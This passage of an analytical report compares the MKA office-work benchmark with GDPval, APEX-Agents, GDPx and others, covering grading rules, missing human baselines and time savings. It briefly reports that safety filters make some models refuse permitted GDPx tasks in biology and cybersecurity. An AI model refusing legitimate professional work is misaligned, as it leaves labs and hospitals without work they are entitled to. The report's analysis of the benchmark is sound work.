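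The method would only partly suit MKA. MKA's agents search the web, and a search query can give away what a task is about, so the enclave would have to block or filter their internet access. The judge would have to run inside the enclave too, or the rubrics would still go to OpenAI. Above all, the method protects a test from the developers whose models take it, but Google wrote this one. An enclave could keep the tasks from Anthropic and OpenAI, leaving Google as the only competitor that knew them.

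A less technical remedy would be for Artificial Analysis to hire experts to write new tasks in the same format and never show them to Google. Each original task took its author three to eight hours, so 50 new tasks would need 150 to 400 hours of expert time, plus a second expert's review. If Carbon did clearly worse against its rivals on the new tasks than on Google's, that would be evidence that Google's tasks favor Carbon. With 50 tasks, the comparison could detect only an advantage of about seven points or more. With 200, the smallest detectable advantage would be between four and five points, which is still more than the gap between first and third place.

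## What does a score say about doing the job?

An MKA score measures how much of an expert's checklist an agent's work satisfies, but not how often an employer could use the work. Claude Fable 5.2's Overall WSR of 73% could come from reports that need an hour of editing or from reports that look finished but give the wrong answer. Several other tests of office work use stricter grading or compare the result with a professional's, and their top scores are much lower.

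### Other tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval is the only one of these tests that directly compares AI work with human work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. Another expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's, without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, compared with 99.8% in MKA's study, because they judged whole pieces of work, including style and relevance, rather than checking stated values.

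In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That model is now several generations old. Artificial Analysis ranks newer models on the public tasks, but its AI judges compare one model's work with another's, so the ranking doesn't show how far any model is from a professional.

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built 33 simulated projects with an average of 166 files each, plus mail, chat and office software. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every check, but tasks have only four checks on average, all of them essential. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the 480 tasks. Both the models and the test have changed since then, and *AutoSwarm* (2026) uses version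 1.1 of the benchmark.

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an exam. The model gets one PDF and one question, has no tools, and answers once. The benchmark includes a question only if at least two leading models made a serious mistake on it, so the low scores are partly by design. One question asks which five companies were first to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company off the list, but most models ignored the footnote. An answer must pass every check, and the top scores in November 2026 were about 33%.

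*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a sister test with 70 requests about large spreadsheets. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score, 38.3%, again with no partial credit.

The longest projects are in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' own test. According to *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the 91 tasks belong to four projects that each last several weeks and together have thousands of input files. Some of the client's requirements are hidden in those files, and the agent has to find them. However, the agent does each task in a separate run, and later tasks can come with standard versions of earlier work, so its mistakes don't carry over. AI judges grade the work against a rubric and also compare its analysis and presentation with another model's. The result is an Elo rating, on which a 30-point lead means winning about 54% of matches.

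GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has the hardest tasks for current models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate, which MKA includes. Fourteen specialized data companies helped make the 206 tasks. The best score was 12% when GDPx came out on 1 November 2026, and 19.3% by 26 November.

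| Test | How an agent earns credit | Leading result |
|---|---|---|
| MKA | Share of weighted checks passed | Claude Fable 5.2, 57% on the climb checks |
| GDPval | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% (2025) |
| APEX-Agents | All checks passed | Gemini 3 Flash, 24.0% (January 2026) |
| GDP.pdf | All checks passed | Gemini 4 Neon, 33.4% |
| AA-Briefcase | Checks, plus comparisons with other models | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 Elo |
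| GDPx | Varies by field, with no partial credit in law and finance by default | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% |

The percentages can't be compared across rows. A model could score 73% on MKA's full rubrics without completing a single task by APEX-Agents' standard. A score of 19.3% on GDPx also doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra can do a fifth of a chip designer's job, because GDPx uses benchmark tasks rather than observed work, and its scores depend partly on strict grading and refusals.

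### Is the designers' comparison fair?

Singh and colleagues' table of rival benchmarks is mostly accurate for APEX-Agents and GDP.pdf. They give APEX-Agents a "partial" for open-ended deliverables, which is reasonable because only 58 of its 480 tasks require a file. They also say, correctly, that its judge doesn't inspect the files visually and with code. The judge gets text that other software has extracted. Their ratings for GDP.pdf match its paper too, but elsewhere in the report they call its material "multi-document", although each question comes with a single PDF.

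The ratings for GDPval are less accurate, with some too low and others too high. Singh and colleagues give it a "no" for grading that combines looking at files with running code, but GDPval's main graders are human experts, who can see a badly placed legend and also click on a cell to check its formula. Singh and colleagues also give it a plain "yes" for work across several kinds of files, although at least half of the public tasks come with one reference file or none. Their "no" for vision has better support, from the experiment in which Gemini 4 Carbon did just as well on GDPval without its image viewer. The table has no column for the audio, video and engineering design files that GDPval also includes.

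Singh and colleagues give GDP.xlsx a "no" for grading as well, even though its judge is an agent that can open the workbook. A "partial", which they give another spreadsheet test, would be more accurate.

The table omits AA-Briefcase, which would probably have been one of the tests most similar to MKA, because its agents can view images, search through many kinds of files and hand in finished documents. None of these corrections would give another test a "yes" in all five columns, but they make MKA look less unusual than it does in the table.

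### Do the same models lead everywhere?

Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are near the top of most of these tests, but their order changes a lot:

| Model | MKA, climb checks | AA-Briefcase | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 1781 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 56% | 1697 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54% | not in the top 15 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 1796 | 12% at launch |
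| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | not in the top 15 | 19.3% |

Fable and Neon are practically tied on MKA, but on AA-Briefcase Fable leads Neon by 84 points, with margins of error of about 11 points. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, but no OpenAI model is among the first 15 entries on AA-Briefcase. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leads AA-Briefcase, ranked fourth or lower on MKA at launch, though being on the panel that defined the climb checks puts it at a disadvantage there.

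This is partly because of what the graders reward. Neon had the highest presentation rating of any model on AA-Briefcase when Artificial Analysis tested it in November, 45 points above Sonnet, but it is eighth overall. A firm that mostly needs attractive slides could choose a different model from the same results than one that mostly needs sound analysis.

Kan and colleagues write that safety filters, which make models refuse some tasks, lower the GDPx scores of Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. They publish a second ranking without the affected fields and argue that either ranking could be considered correct. A hospital or laboratory should probably use the ranking that includes refusals, because it can't use a model that refuses the work.

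The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which doesn't include MKA, has three tests of knowledge work. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the index, and GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA for 5% each. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version in October 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google each led one of the three. The index also mainly tests text, so a construction firm that picks a model by its rank would learn little about how well the model reads drawings.

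### What 73% means to an employer

Suppose the landlord with the old office building now wants to know what repairs will cost. The folder has a surveyor's report with photographs, a list of eleven defects and a contractor's price list. One photograph shows a crack in the beam under the stairs that isn't on the list of defects. The listed repairs cost $90,000, and repairing the beam would add $60,000.

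Two agents each submit an estimate. An invented rubric gives a quarter of the credit to presentation, in line with the split Google reportedly described in its blog post.

| Part of the rubric | Weight | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven listed repairs, correctly priced | 60% | pass | pass |
| Layout, labels and source notes | 25% | pass | fail |
| Cracked beam found and priced | 10% | fail | pass |
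| Correct total | 5% | fail | pass |
| **Overall WSR** | | **85%** | **75%** |

Estimate A scores higher but is dangerous. The landlord would budget $90,000 for a $150,000 job and leave people walking on stairs with a cracked beam. Estimate B looks amateurish, but an assistant could move it into the right template in half an hour.

The mistake in A is also much harder to find than the problem with B, which anyone who opens B can see. Nothing in A looks wrong, so the landlord would have to go through all the photographs again, which is a large part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

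This happened in MKA's road-repair task. Without its image viewer, Carbon missed the pothole every time and still averaged 65% on the full rubric.

The ten-point gap between the two estimates is more than twice the gap between Fable and GPT-6 Astra on Overall WSR. Averaging over 200 tasks removes a lot of luck, but if one model tends to make A's kind of mistake and another tends to make B's, the more useful model could still have the lower score.

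The average also doesn't show how many deliverables are good enough to send. Singh and colleagues have reasons for not counting perfect deliverables, but the two measures can differ widely. On APEX-Agents, the best model passed 39.5% of the checks on average and completed 24.0% of the tasks. About a third of its runs earned partial credit, typically for around half of the checks, and each of those runs would have given a client an incomplete answer.

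An employer would also want to know how consistent an agent is. Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times. GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 11.0% all eight times. MKA runs each task once, so it can't show whether an agent that got the landlord's estimate right would get it right again.

### How much time would it save?

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what AI help would be worth under a simple rule. A professional lets the model try once and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole job by hand. The expected time is

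$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time to review its work, *H* is the time to do the job by hand, and *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough.

On GDPval's public tasks, professionals took 404 minutes on average to do the job and 109 to review a model's work. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes, and experts preferred its work to the professional's 39% of the time. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the job the other 61% of the time, the expected total is about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, although GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast. With these figures, using a model whose work is good enough less than 28% of the time would take longer than working without it.

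MKA's 73% can't be used as *w* in the formula, because it is a share of checks rather than of deliverables. Using it would imply that the professional becomes about 1.8 times as fast. But if a set of reports averaged 73% and only 30% of them were usable, the professional would be only 1.02 times as fast.

The formula is also too pessimistic in assuming that a professional throws away everything that isn't good enough, which nobody would do with Estimate B. But it is too optimistic in leaving out the consequences of a serious mistake that the review misses.

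The time it takes to find and correct the mistakes therefore matters most, and Singh and colleagues didn't measure it. Measuring it would be fairly cheap. Google DeepMind could ask experts to correct the 50 deliverables from its study of the AI judge until they would be willing to send them to a client, and record how long this takes.

The answer would also help buyers compare prices. A professional's review of a GDPval task cost $86 on average, more than twice the $35.28 that Fable costs per MKA task. Fable costs about $30 more per task than Carbon, which is roughly the price of half an hour of a professional's time at GDPval's wages. Fable would be worth the extra money if its drafts took half an hour less to correct, but the two models' MKA scores are too close to tell whether they do.

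### No human score to compare with

Nobody has published a professional's score on MKA. The expert who wrote each task also wrote its rubric and a reference answer, so that answer should pass almost every criterion. A fairer baseline would come from another architect or radiologist who gets the same prompt and files but hasn't seen the rubric.

A competent professional might well score below 100%. With about 71 checks per task, they could leave out a label, round a figure differently or think that a requirement was unimportant. Fable's 73% would look impressive if professionals averaged 80%, but well short of professional work if they averaged 97%.

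The headline score is even harder to interpret without a human baseline. Earlier AI models had trouble with the climb checks, but an architect might pass nearly all of them at a glance. Fable's score of 57% on those checks doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to matching a professional.

Vidgen and colleagues had experts who hadn't worked on the APEX-Agents tasks do 96 of them from scratch. These experts found minor problems in the prompt, rubric or labels of about one task in ten, which the team then fixed. The tasks took them 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours that experts had estimated. At the same rate of problems, MKA would have about 20 flawed tasks. A second expert reviewed MKA's tasks, but doing a task can reveal problems that reading it misses.

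For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues also had new experts rate the severity of the failures in a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and about 26% were "bad", or not fit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In almost a quarter of cases, the new expert thought GPT-5's work had been better. MKA's judge could report whether the beam is in the landlord's estimate, but its verdicts distinguish an embarrassing omission from a dangerous one only through weights that go no higher than 5.

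### The part of the job before the prompt

Managers' instructions are often much vaguer than MKA's prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of vaguer prompts by cutting GDPval's to 42% of their original length on average. They removed hints such as where to find certain data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts because it had trouble working out the missing context. It's an old model, and newer ones may do better, but a score on complete instructions probably overstates how well an agent would do with a two-line email.

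A lot of office work also has no deliverable. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession and another 38% on meetings, messages and administration. Even an agent that did every core task perfectly would therefore cover less than half of their working time. The respondents were well-paid specialists from one company's marketplace, so the figures don't describe offices in general.

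### Do better scores lead to better work?

There is a reasonable case that gains on benchmarks carry over to real work. GDPval's tasks came from real work, and its graders were experts who didn't know which deliverable was the AI's. They preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time, o4-mini's 29.1%, o3's 35.2% and GPT-5's 39.0%. OpenAI's newer models also improved on exams and coding tests over this period. That experts noticed progress in reports and slide decks too suggests the models weren't only learning to pass benchmarks.

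There is also direct evidence that one skill MKA tests, checking the look of finished pages, improves work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a new prompt that told it to convert its finished files to images and check them for mistakes before submitting them. The share of runs in which it looked at its own pages rose from 15% to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Human experts preferred its work about five percentage points more often. The prompt also gave other advice, so the gain may not have come entirely from looking. But the result suggests that an agent that learns to check its pages to score well on MKA would also please clients.
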